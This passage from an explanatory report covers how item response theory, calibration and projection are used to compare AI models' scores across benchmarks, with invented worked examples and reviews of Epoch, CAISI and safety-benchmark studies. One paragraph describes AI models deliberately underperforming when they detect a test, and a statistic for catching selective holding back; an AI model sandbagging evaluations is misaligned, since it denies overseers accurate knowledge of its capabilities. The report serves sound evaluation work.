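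IRT also needs a lot of data. For the SAT, Cook and Eignor report that analysts using the three-parameter model typically had 2,500 to 3,000 test-takers for each question. With thirty reference models, even the Rasch model leaves a standard error of about 0.4 logits on the difficulty of a task of medium difficulty. Errors for individual tasks partly cancel when the analyst compares the average difficulties of two suites, and the case of A and B requires only that comparison.

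### Two suites with nothing in common

The Rasch formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so if A adds 5 to the ability of each of its models and to the difficulty of each task in X, every predicted chance of success stays the same. The scale has no natural zero, so the analyst or the software has to choose one. Cook and Eignor describe a program, LOGIST, that sets the average ability of the test-takers to zero. If A and B each ran it on their own models and suite, +1 would mean one unit above the average of the models in that run, so a model at +1 on A's scale and a model at +1 on B's could be far apart in ability.

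The same freedom affects the earlier case in which separate groups of models averaged 40% on X and 50% on Y. In logits, 40% is about −0.4 and 50% is 0, so B's group did 0.4 logits better on Y than A's group did on X. The analyst can explain this gap in any number of ways. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table treats every model as having its group's average ability.

| Assumption | B's group is abler by | X is harder than Y by | Prediction on X for B's new model |
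|---|---|---|---|
| The suites are equally hard | 0.4 logits | 0 | 80% |
| The groups are equally able | 0 | 0.4 logits | 73% |
| B's group is one logit abler | 1.0 logit | −0.6 logits | 88% |

All three rows fit the data equally well. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for a Rasch analysis program, explains that the disconnection does not affect measures of fit or standard errors. An analyst could therefore publish a combined scale with excellent fit and small errors, even though its comparisons between the two groups depended on an arbitrary constant. The program looks for disconnected blocks of data and warns the user. For data already collected, the manual suggests running the analysis twice, once assuming that the tasks are alike and once assuming that the groups are alike. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, admits that such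 assumptions are always somewhat arbitrary. They are more plausible when an organizer has assigned people to tasks at random than when two competing companies have each tested their own products.

An anchor, a set of tasks common to both analyses, removes the ambiguity. In an example from Cook and Eignor, two Rasch analyses share 20 tasks, whose average difficulty is 0.76 in the first and 0.43 in the second. Since the tasks are the same, the difference must come from where the zero of each scale was set, and adding 0.33 to every ability and difficulty in the second analysis puts both on one scale. Under the two-parameter model the unit of the scale can also differ, so the analyst must stretch the second scale as well, by a factor of 1.09 in their example. The tutorial *IRT Equating using mirt* describes two alternatives, which are to fix the shared tasks at their difficulties from the first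 analysis, or to analyse all the data at once and treat responses to tasks a group never took as missing.

One shared task is enough in principle, but it would make a poor anchor. With thirty models in each group, the constant would have a standard error of more than half a logit, which is larger than the gap between X and Y. Twenty shared tasks would reduce the standard error to about an eighth of a logit.

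Shared tasks can also fail to connect two groups if the groups are too far apart. Linacre took ten years to notice this problem in the judges' marks for Olympic figure skating. The best five performances received only 58s and 59s on a 60-point scale, and none of the other 75 received more than 58. The marks showed that the five were better, but a Rasch analysis could not estimate by how much. The same would happen if every new AI model solved every task in an anchor and every old one failed them all. An anchor for two generations needs tasks of intermediate difficulty, which some models in each generation solve and others fail.

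### The calibrated answer for B's model

In the invented case the reference models took both suites, so they connect the suites themselves. Their averages of 40% and 50% suggest that X's tasks are 0.4 logits harder than Y's. If the tasks within each suite are equally hard, the Rasch calculation for B's new model has three steps:

- ability relative to Y's tasks: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386 logits
- ability relative to X's tasks: 1.386 − 0.4 = 0.986 logits
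- predicted success rate on X: 1 / (1 + e^−0.986) = 0.73

The predicted success rate on X is therefore 73%, above A's threshold of 60%. If Y has 50 tasks, the standard error of the model's ability is 0.35 logits, and the 95% range for its success rate on X is about 57% to 84%. The difficulty gap is also uncertain, but with thirty reference models and 50 tasks in each suite, its standard error would be only about 0.08 logits, which hardly widens the range. The range is for the model's success rate over an unlimited number of tasks like those in X. If X also had 50 tasks, chance variation on those tasks would raise the standard deviation of the prediction from about 7 percentage points to about 9.

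This calculation doesn't account for the observed spread of scores on X. Under the Rasch model, a standard deviation of 20 points on Y implies about 19 points on X, but the reference models' scores on X had a standard deviation of only 15. Strong and weak models are closer together on X than the formula predicts, so a strong model should gain less on X.

The two-parameter model can allow for this. Near the averages, 20 points on Y are worth about 0.8 logits and 15 points on X about 0.625. Dividing the second by the first gives X's tasks a slope of 0.78 if Y's tasks have a slope of 1. To keep a model that scores 50% on Y at 40% on X, the difficulty of X's tasks must then be 0.51. The prediction for B's model becomes:

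0.78 × (1.386 − 0.51) = 0.68 logits, or about 66%

The 95% range is now about 54% to 77%. The slope is a rough value, because luck causes part of the spread in each suite's scores, and that part may be larger in one suite than in the other. Still, the Rasch prediction of 73% is hard to defend when the reference scores contradict one of its assumptions. With unequal slopes, X is also no longer the harder suite for every model. The formula predicts that models scoring below about 14% on Y will score higher on X.

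Linear equating turned the same 80% into 62.5%. It treats a percentage point as the same size everywhere on the scale, but in logits a point near the top is larger. Cook and Eignor list as an advantage of IRT that it gives conversions at every level of ability, including the top of the scale. For B's model, that advantage depends on the formula still being correct at a level where there are few reference models to check it against.

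### What the calculation assumes

IRT models like these assume that the tasks measure one dimension of ability, because they describe each test-taker with a single number, θ. Cook and Eignor point out that equating in general doesn't require this, since two forms can both mix algebra and geometry if they mix them in the same way. If finding flaws in code and moving through a network are separate skills, no single θ predicts both sets of results for an AI model that is good at only one of them.

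The models also assume that tasks are independent once ability is fixed, so that knowing whether a test-taker solved one task doesn't help predict whether it will solve another. Suites of AI tasks can easily violate this assumption. Several tasks may come from one template or use the same software environment, and an AI model that can't operate the environment will fail every task that uses it. In an extreme case, Y's 50 tasks might form ten families of five in which a model always solves all five or none. Y would then provide only as much information as ten tasks. The standard error for B's model would rise from 0.35 to 0.79 logits, and the Rasch range for its success rate on X would widen from 57–84% to 36–93%.

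Finally, the difficulties must be the same in every group of test-takers, apart from a constant shift when analysts have set the zero differently. An analyst can check this by estimating the difficulties separately in each group and comparing them. Suppose X's tasks are only 0.1 logits harder than Y's for one company's models, perhaps because the company trains heavily on code and X is mostly code, but 0.7 logits harder for another company's models. If each company supplies half of the reference models, the average gap is still about 0.4 logits. But the 80% on Y would predict 78% on X with the first company's gap and 67% with the second's.

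Mislevy argued that calibration turns into statistical moderation when the type of task interacts with the group in this way. The calculation looks the same, but the 0.4 logits now describe how a particular set of models did on the tasks, so the link is good only for comparisons relative to that set.

### What a calibrated result allows

If the assumptions hold, B can claim that its model's ability is about 1.4 logits above the difficulty of Y's tasks, with a 95% margin of about 0.7 either way. It can compare this ability with that of a model tested only on X and predict its own model's success rate on X, with a stated range. It can't present the prediction as a score on X, because the two suites may differ in precision, and a table of matching scores would not show how many models are really above a given line. Cook and Eignor also warn that many practitioners wrongly expect IRT to equate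 tests that differ greatly in content, difficulty or reliability.

Developer A could use calibrated results to restate its threshold as an ability. Under the Rasch model, 60% on X corresponds to about 0.8 logits, or 69% on Y. With the slope of 0.78, it corresponds to about 1.0 logit, or 74% on Y. A could then require stronger safeguards unless an AI model's whole 95% range was below the threshold. To avoid them under the Rasch model, an AI model would have to score below about 56% on Y if the suite had 50 tasks, or below about 63% if it had 200. This would reverse the incentive that unequal reliability creates when developers can choose their test, because a short, noisy suite would make it harder to show that a model was below the threshold.

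## Calibrated scales now used to compare AI models

A developer can state its threshold as an ability only if someone maintains a scale of ability. Several organizations now fit such scales to AI models, mostly with data from benchmarks, which are task suites that many developers share. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses its own scale to compare American and Chinese models. Another group of researchers has fitted IRT models to benchmarks of safe behaviour.

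### The method behind the Epoch index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind Epoch's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores, or roughly seven per model. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself with consistent harnesses. The other results came from outside sources, which generally used different harnesses for different models.

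The researchers used the two-parameter curve from IRT but fitted it to average scores on whole benchmarks, because results for single tasks are often unavailable. Each AI model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. To fix the scale's zero and unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which corresponds to 93%.

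In Ho and colleagues' work, AI models scored on several benchmarks connect those benchmarks, just as the reference models connect X and Y in the invented case. For this reason the researchers left out any model with three or fewer scores. A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, in which case the comparison between them passes through other models and benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call WinoGrande the anchor, but it doesn't connect the benchmarks the way shared tasks connect two tests.

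The curve explains 86% of the variance in the scores, but any formula that puts GPT-5 above GPT-4 and research mathematics above common sense will explain much of it. Within single benchmarks, the curve explained an average of 71% of the variance for those with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. Based on the mean squared error, it typically misses a score by about 10 percentage points. In the invented case, the two-parameter calculation predicted that B's new model would score 66% on X. If that calculation typically misses by as much as Ho and colleagues' curve, the 95% range for the score would be about 47% to 85%, and A's threshold of 60% falls well within it.

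Some of the misses follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, the curve predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests models with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google more for images. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension besides general capability that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Predictions from the general scale would therefore probably be too low for Claude models on a cyber suite made up mostly of coding.

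Ho and colleagues say that no single number can capture what an AI model can do. They used one for simplicity, to see whether it would still be informative. It seems to be informative about trends. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the estimated pace of progress at the frontier stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the repeats, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. The scale also predicts METR's time horizons fairly well. Changing the benchmark that sets the scale's zero point made little difference.

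They also checked whether developers had trained their models for particular benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on others. This difference equals two or three months of progress, but it was not statistically significant.

Ho and colleagues drew each error bar by moving one model's capability until the total error of the fit rose by 5%. A long bar means that a wide range of capability values fits the data nearly as well. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, the bar has no stated chance of containing the true value. Uncertainty is greatest for the newest benchmarks. Few AI models have done well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Developers would face the same problem when placing a new and very difficult hazard suite on a scale.

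### How CAISI arrived at "about 8 months"

CAISI fits its scale to individual tasks using the Rasch model, which gives every task the same slope. CAISI (2026) applied it to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The analysis covered 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that help connect past models with new ones. CAISI controlled the harness and the token budget, so its data are more uniform than Epoch's.

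The results are in points, like chess ratings. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 200-point lead multiplies them by about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three. One logit is about 174 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, each with a 95% margin of just under 30 points. CAISI says it chose the Rasch model for its simplicity and predictive performance, but it did not publish a measure of the model's fit alongside these results.

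CAISI converted points into months by plotting the scores of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and drawing a trend line through each group. V4 came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI gave no uncertainty interval for this lag. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by some 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. V4's margin of 28 points would then correspond to only about two weeks.

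The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, CAISI found V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek itself claimed less. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that the company's paper put the model three to six months behind the frontier, and adds that the gap felt larger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in comments carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, cited estimates of an American lead of roughly seven months. That agrees with CAISI's figure, but it is weak confirmation if the estimates rely on similar benchmarks.

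CAISI's own results show why the answer depends so much on the selection:

| Domain | Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 90% |
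| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 94% | 96% |

V4 is 199 points behind Opus 4.6 overall but scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks. In the Rasch model, a 199-point lead means about three times the odds of success on every task. Opus 4.6 averaged 94% on the three mathematics benchmarks. If the problems were all equally hard, V4 should have averaged just over 80%, but it averaged 96%. Differences in difficulty would explain part of that gap, since both AI models can solve the easy problems, and chance may explain some more. Still, a single ability score doesn't describe these two models well.

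The total therefore depends on the weights. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. That is reasonable, but there is no statistical reason for abstract reasoning to count as much as software engineering. An analyst who used only science and mathematics would have put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticized the evaluation on other grounds. It suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It pointed out that the gap between American and Chinese models grows on CAISI's chart but has stayed fairly steady on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models. The two organizations use different tasks and units, so the gap can grow on one scale and stay constant on the other without either organization having made a mistake.

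CAISI can partly answer the charge of bias. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them after seeing V4's results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. However, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public, so outsiders can't rerun two of the benchmarks on which V4 did worst.

### A cyber score from 41 tasks

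CAISI also fits a separate scale to cyber tasks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why this is useful, since inferring the model's hacking ability from the general scale would have given too low an estimate. When GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, came out in June 2026, its overall capabilities were similar to those of the six-month-old GPT-5.2, but its cyber capabilities were similar to those of the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6.

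Even "cyber" covers more than one skill. CAISI tested recent models on ExploitBench, where an AI model has to build an attack from a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and on CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 hacking puzzles. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on ExploitBench, with 38% and 41%, but 48% and 71% on CTF-Archive. The CTF-Archive gap is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

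The Chinese company Moonshot AI hosted its model Kimi K3 in a way that limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes estimated the model's place on the cyber scale from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. Other models on the scale were tested on more tasks from more areas of cyber. If the institutes had placed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from ExploitBench alone, the two would have looked nearly equal.

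The institutes warn that Kimi K3's interval is wider than those of other models, but they show it only on a chart, without figures. Its size can be estimated roughly from the model's score of 32% on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. If each task were a single pass-or-fail item and all were equally hard, the standard error would be 0.33 logits and the 95% margin about 115 points either way. But ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags per task, for steps such as crashing the program. If every flag were an independent item, the margin would be only about 30 points. The flags are not independent, since a model that gets stuck early also misses the later ones, so a reasonable margin lies somewhere between the two. Neither calculation includes the error from using one kind of cyber task to represent them all.

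The score also doesn't show whether a model achieved arbitrary code execution, which anyone setting a capability threshold would want to know. This is the most serious step on ExploitBench and lets an attacker take over the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never did, and its 32% came entirely from less serious steps.

The institutes ran one more test, which did not count toward the score. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A developer whose threshold was "can complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network" would have to treat that one success as evidence, whatever the model's position on the cyber scale.

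### Three dimensions of safe behaviour

Researchers have also applied IRT to what AI models are willing to do. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, others whether it refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and one whether it tells the truth. The scores measure behaviour and are not hazard results, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know how.

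The researchers fitted a two-parameter curve to each question, with a separate scale for each benchmark. They set each scale's zero and unit by assuming that abilities follow a standard bell curve. They then examined how the eight abilities relate across the 134 models with complete scores.

A single dimension explained 47% of the variance but fit poorly. Its RMSEA, an index of error, was 0.32, and researchers usually want a value below about 0.08. Two dimensions explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. Only the three-dimensional version met the usual standard on another index of fit, though one variant of a common test for the number of dimensions supported just two.

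The main dimension is strictness in refusing. AI models that did well on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, also tended to do well on the similar SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89). But scores on both benchmarks had correlations of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model does well by answering harmless requests. If an analyst averaged the three benchmarks, an AI model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing could both get middling scores. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. The remaining dimension, which the researchers call contextual harm, had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

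The study is also relevant to CAISI's choice of the Rasch model, which assumes that all questions have the same slope. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on eight benchmarks and rejected it for all eight. Within each benchmark, the slopes varied by a factor of about ten. The questions were about safe behaviour, so the result may not hold for CAISI's tasks. But it is a reason for CAISI to run the same test, because a wrong assumption about slopes can change how far apart two AI models appear to be.

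IRT can also help when AI models perform below their ability because they detect a test, which may affect comparisons of hazard results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for models that fail easy questions while passing hard ones. They instructed AI models to be extremely cautious on only some of the HarmBench questions. Their statistic caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. The statistic works only when a model holds back selectively. A model that holds back evenly on every task looks less able, and evaluators have to compare it with its own earlier results to notice.

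### Too few models, and too many alike

CAISI calibrated its questions with 35 AI models, whereas testing companies use thousands of people. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) reports that, in simulations from *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Han Jiang and colleagues, 2026), small samples of AI models can make task estimates and rankings unstable. Samples that don't follow a bell curve or that fall into clusters can have the same effect, and models from the same few companies are likely to cluster.

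Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the instability in real data. They split their AI models at random into two halves, fitted the curves to each half separately, and picked the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their slope on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. The steep slopes were mostly due to which models happened to be in the sample.

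Regularization, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, raised the shares to 68% and 76%. The researchers recommend it as standard practice for samples of this size. Ho and colleagues also used a form of it. Regularization makes estimates steadier, but where data are scarce it also makes the results depend more on the analyst's assumptions about what is typical.

Land and Bikel (2026) dealt with the clustering in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* by choosing 114 AI models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. Developers A and B could apply the same rule to their reference models.

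The same study found that some answer keys were wrong. When strong AI models fail a question more often than weak ones do, the key may be wrong. Of the 200 questions that Land and Bikel's method flagged most strongly, 95% had a wrong key, though this figure rests largely on judgements by other AI models. One model agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have included the benchmark questions, or that its makers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either would inflate the model's estimated ability.

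Small samples also limit what an analyst can learn about a single link. Costa linked the two versions of METR's time horizon suite using the seven AI models that had results on both. A doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6), so the new suite probably stretches the scale as well as shifting it. With seven models, Costa could reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models. His analysis is a single-author preprint that treats the old horizons as free of error, so these numbers are approximate.

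### A procedure named "score equating"

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, ranked AI models with a procedure they call score equating. They gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about 10% of the possible results. For each benchmark they fitted a curve that gives the expected score at each level of a shared ability. Ho and colleagues, whom they cite as a precedent, used a very similar method.

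The procedure isn't equating in the strict sense, because the benchmarks differ in content and reliability, and developers ran them with different harnesses. "Calibration" is the better word, though even that assumes that all 148 benchmarks measure one ability. Lin and Lin took the word "equating" from IRT methods for equating test forms, but they make claims only about rankings.

Those rankings predicted results on other benchmarks moderately well. When Lin and Lin held back some benchmarks and predicted the order of AI models on them, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order averaged between 0.80 and 0.84, depending on which models they included. A simpler method that fits a straight line for each benchmark did slightly better in both cases. The results therefore don't show that the curves improve predictions of rank, though the curves may have other uses.

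Lin and Lin's main contribution is a method that gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. Under equal weights, a benchmark entered five times counts five times. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method, where splitting a benchmark in two doubles its influence. When Lin and Lin deliberately added duplicates, models moved by an average of 0.63 places with their method, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. A general scale with many cyber benchmarks and only one on biology would need a similar correction, or it would gradually come to measure mostly cyber ability.

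These scales' reliance on developers' own reports is harder to correct. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made V4 look about two months behind instead of eight. A statistical method can adjust for the difficulty of the tests a developer reports, but it can't easily adjust for the developer choosing tests that suit its model.

### From general capability to a particular hazard

The Epoch and CAISI scales support claims about general capability when the differences are large, but they don't support fine rankings. On CAISI's mix of tasks, GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead of V4, because the gap of 460 points is many times larger than the margins of error. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, but the 95% margin on the difference is about 54 points if the errors are independent, so the order could be due to chance. The ten strongest models that Ho and colleagues scored were within about 0.2 units of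 one another, or roughly four months of progress, and a different set of benchmarks could well reorder them.

A statement such as "eight months behind" is also legitimate if it comes with the names of the benchmarks and their weights. Without them, readers can't tell whether the gap comes from the AI models or from the selection of tests.

A general scale gives much weaker support for a claim about one hazard. Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, only Cybench is specifically about hacking, and none is about biological weapons. General capability and hacking ability tend to rise together, so a high position on their scale is a reason to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities soon. A low position is a poor reason to skip the tests, however, because GLM-5.2 was stronger in cyber than expected from its general position, and a developer could train a model with much more uneven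 abilities.

A scale for one hazard is better if it includes several test suites that cover different parts of the construct. CAISI's cyber scale can support the claim that one AI model is more capable than another across the tasks used to fit the scale. The claim for Kimi K3 has to be narrower, because the institutes placed it on the scale using exploit development alone. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes no such scale for biology. Its biological test contains sensitive questions, but CAISI scored only whether the models answered and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were correct.

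None of these scales sets a score above which an AI model is dangerous. In the invented case, suppose an outside body placed B's new model 200 points above A's strongest model on a general scale. Developer A would learn that it has a more capable competitor, but not whether B's model would reach 60% on X. To find out, someone would have to add X to the scale by running it on many of the AI models already there, and then check whether the prediction errors on X differ between companies as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

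## Projection, which predicts the score on a test not taken

Once evaluators have run X and Y on the same AI models, they can use projection to predict a model's score on X from its score on Y, with a range of likely error. Projection doesn't require a common scale or assume that the two tests measure the same construct. For example, Moses mentions tables that predict a student's SAT score from an earlier PSAT score.

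Developer A's question is of this kind: would B's new model, which scored 80% on Y, reach 60% on X?

### The regression formula

The usual method is linear regression, which finds the straight line with the smallest squared errors when an analyst predicts X from Y. The formula is the one for linear equating with the correlation, r, added:

predicted x = m(X) + r × [s(X) / s(Y)] × (y − m(Y))

For B's model, the reference models' results give 40 + 0.8 × (15/20) × (80 − 50) = 58.

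Actual scores scatter around the line. The typical size of the scatter is the residual standard deviation:

s(X) × √(1 − r²) = 15 × √(1 − 0.64) = 9

If the scatter follows a bell curve, about 95% of models that score 80% on Y will score between 40% and 76% on X. A's threshold is 2 points above the prediction, so B's model has about a 41% chance of reaching it.

That range is calculated as if the line were known exactly. With thirty reference models, allowing for error in the line widens the range only slightly, to about 39–77%. With twelve models, the range would be about 35–81%.

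### Why equating gave a higher score

Linear equating converted the same 80% into 62.5% by keeping B's model 1.5 standard deviations above average on both suites. Regression multiplies the 1.5 by the correlation, so it predicts a score only 1.2 standard deviations above average.

The figure is smaller because a very high score on Y usually comes partly from causes that won't help on X, such as a lucky run or skill at a kind of task that only Y contains. Regression also gives a less extreme prediction for very low scores. For a model that scored 20% on Y, it predicts 22% on X, while equating gives 17.5%.

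Regression pulls the prediction towards the average of the reference models, which may be the wrong average. Suppose B's model belongs to a stronger generation that averages 80% on Y and 62.5% on X. A regression fitted to that generation would predict 62.5% for B's model, because its score on Y is average for that generation. An analyst who has only older reference models can't tell how much of a new model's lead on Y will carry over to X. The prediction of 58% may well be too low for a frontier model.

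### A table that works in one direction

Projecting the 58% back onto Y doesn't return 80%. The formula for that direction uses the other ratio of standard deviations:

50 + 0.8 × (20/15) × (58 − 40) = 69

Both results are correct. Models that score 80% on Y average 58% on X, and models that score 58% on X average 69% on Y. A developer therefore needs a separate table for each direction.

This causes trouble when A restates its threshold of 60% on X as a score on Y. Models that score exactly 60% on X average 71% on Y, but a model has to score 83% on Y before its predicted X score reaches 60%. A developer that wanted to avoid the stronger safeguards would argue for 83%, although a model with that score has an even chance of reaching 60% on X, and a model that scores 71% already has about a one in five chance.

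### How much one score says about another

Without a score on Y, the best guess for any reference model's X score is the average, 40%, and the guess typically misses by 15 points. With a Y score the typical miss falls to 9 points. Neil Dorans's index expresses this as a proportional reduction in uncertainty:

1 − √(1 − r²) = 1 − 0.6 = 40%

Analysts more often report r², which is 64% here and sounds better because it measures error in squared points. The table shows what other correlations would mean for B's model, all else equal.

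| Correlation | Predicted score on X | Residual standard deviation | Reduction in uncertainty | Chance of reaching 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 13.0 points | 13% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 9.0 points | 40% | 41% |
| 0.866 | 59% | 7.5 points | 50% | 47% |
| 0.95 | 61% | 4.7 points | 69% | 62% |

Dorans sets a minimum correlation of 0.866 for one-to-one tables, which corresponds to a 50% reduction in uncertainty. Readers tend to treat the matching score in such a table as a prediction. Dorans considers these predictions too biased when the correlation is below that minimum, and he thinks the analyst should then publish a projection instead. X and Y fall short of the minimum.

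Moses worked out a similar index for aligned scores used as predictions. The index is 1 − √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two tests. It is 37% for X and Y, and reaches 50% at a correlation of 0.875. At a correlation of 0.5 it is zero, so converted scores would predict no better than a guess of 40% for every model, and at lower correlations they would do worse.

### Writing papers in Oregon and Arizona

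Mislevy gives an example from state writing tests in which the link fails almost completely for individuals. Six papers that all had the same score on Oregon's scale ranged over almost the whole of Arizona's scale. A regression would have to predict the same Arizona score for all six, so it would miss at least one by nearly half the scale. Six papers are too few to estimate the relation between the two scales, but they show that an Oregon score could be of very little use in predicting how Arizona would score a particular paper.

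### The American survey and the international one

American states have long wanted to compare their students with those of other countries. Nearly all states take part in NAEP, the national survey, but few have taken TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science. Researchers have therefore tried several times to predict states' TIMSS results from their NAEP results.

The first attempt linked the 1996 NAEP to the 1995 TIMSS. Separate samples of students had taken the two tests, so *Linking The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) and The Third International* (Johnson, 1998) matched the averages and spreads of the samples, which is a form of statistical moderation. Minnesota had taken TIMSS itself, and its predicted eighth-grade results were close to its real ones. The fourth-grade predictions for Minnesota and Colorado were considerably too high. Nobody established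 why, according to the *2000 NAEP--1999, TIMSS Linking Report* (2005) from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the US government agency responsible for NAEP. Johnson considered the eighth-grade link good enough for a rough ranking of states against countries, but probably not for detailed analysis.

A projection needs scores from students who took both tests. In 2000 researchers gave TIMSS to about 1,700 students who had also taken NAEP, but relative to the national average, the group did worse on TIMSS than on NAEP. *Projecting NAEP Proficient Levels to TIMSS Countries* (Bailey, Huo and colleagues, 2023) calculates that in mathematics the group was 0.06 standard deviations below the national average on NAEP and about 0.26 below it on TIMSS. In science the group was slightly above average on NAEP and 0.18 below on TIMSS. Perhaps the students made less effort on an extra test.

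Whatever the cause, a regression fitted to this group would predict scores that are too low for the country as a whole. A student with an average NAEP score would get a predicted TIMSS score about 0.2 standard deviations below average. The residual standard deviation would not reveal the problem, because it measures how widely this group's scores scatter around the line, not whether the line fits other students. In the invented case, an error of that size amounts to 3 points on X, enough to move B's model from 58% to 61%.

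NCES used a better design in 2011. It put NAEP and TIMSS questions in the same booklets and gave the booklets to national samples. About 5,700 students took mixed booklets in mathematics and 6,000 in science during the NAEP testing season, and another 10,400 students took them during the TIMSS season. Students in nine states also took the full TIMSS, so NCES could compare predicted scores with actual ones.

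NCES's *NAEP-TIMSS Linking Study* reports that projection, calibration and statistical moderation all gave similar predictions for the states. This may be partly because state averages lie fairly close to the national average, where the formulas hardly differ. If the correlation were 0.9, regression and linear alignment would differ by only 0.03 standard deviations for a state 0.3 standard deviations above average. For B's model, far from the average and with a lower correlation, they differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The agreement in the NAEP study is therefore little reason to expect the methods to agree on the score of an outlying AI model.

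NCES chose moderation for the published scores because it was the simplest of the three. Some predictions for the nine states still missed the real results, so NCES adjusted the predictions in two steps. It first allowed for students who had received help on NAEP that TIMSS does not offer, such as extra time. It then fitted a correction to the remaining gaps in the nine states and applied it to all the predictions. The correction may have improved the estimates, but it was fitted to the same nine states used to check them, so a closer match in those states would be little evidence that the predictions were accurate elsewhere. NCES published the results in *U.S. States in a Global Context* and told readers not to interpret predicted TIMSS scores as actual ones.

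A score described as "predicted" or "projected" may not come from projection. NCES calls its published scores "predicted", and Bailey and colleagues use "projecting" in their title, but both used moderation. When a developer says it has projected a score, readers should check whether its formula includes the correlation.

### From benchmarks to time horizons

Most AI benchmarks consist of short questions. Long tasks, in which a model acts on its own for hours, are slow and expensive to run, so accurately predicting their results from short benchmarks could save evaluators a lot of work. Ho and colleagues tested whether a model's position on their capability scale, fitted to 38 benchmarks, could predict its time horizon as measured by METR.

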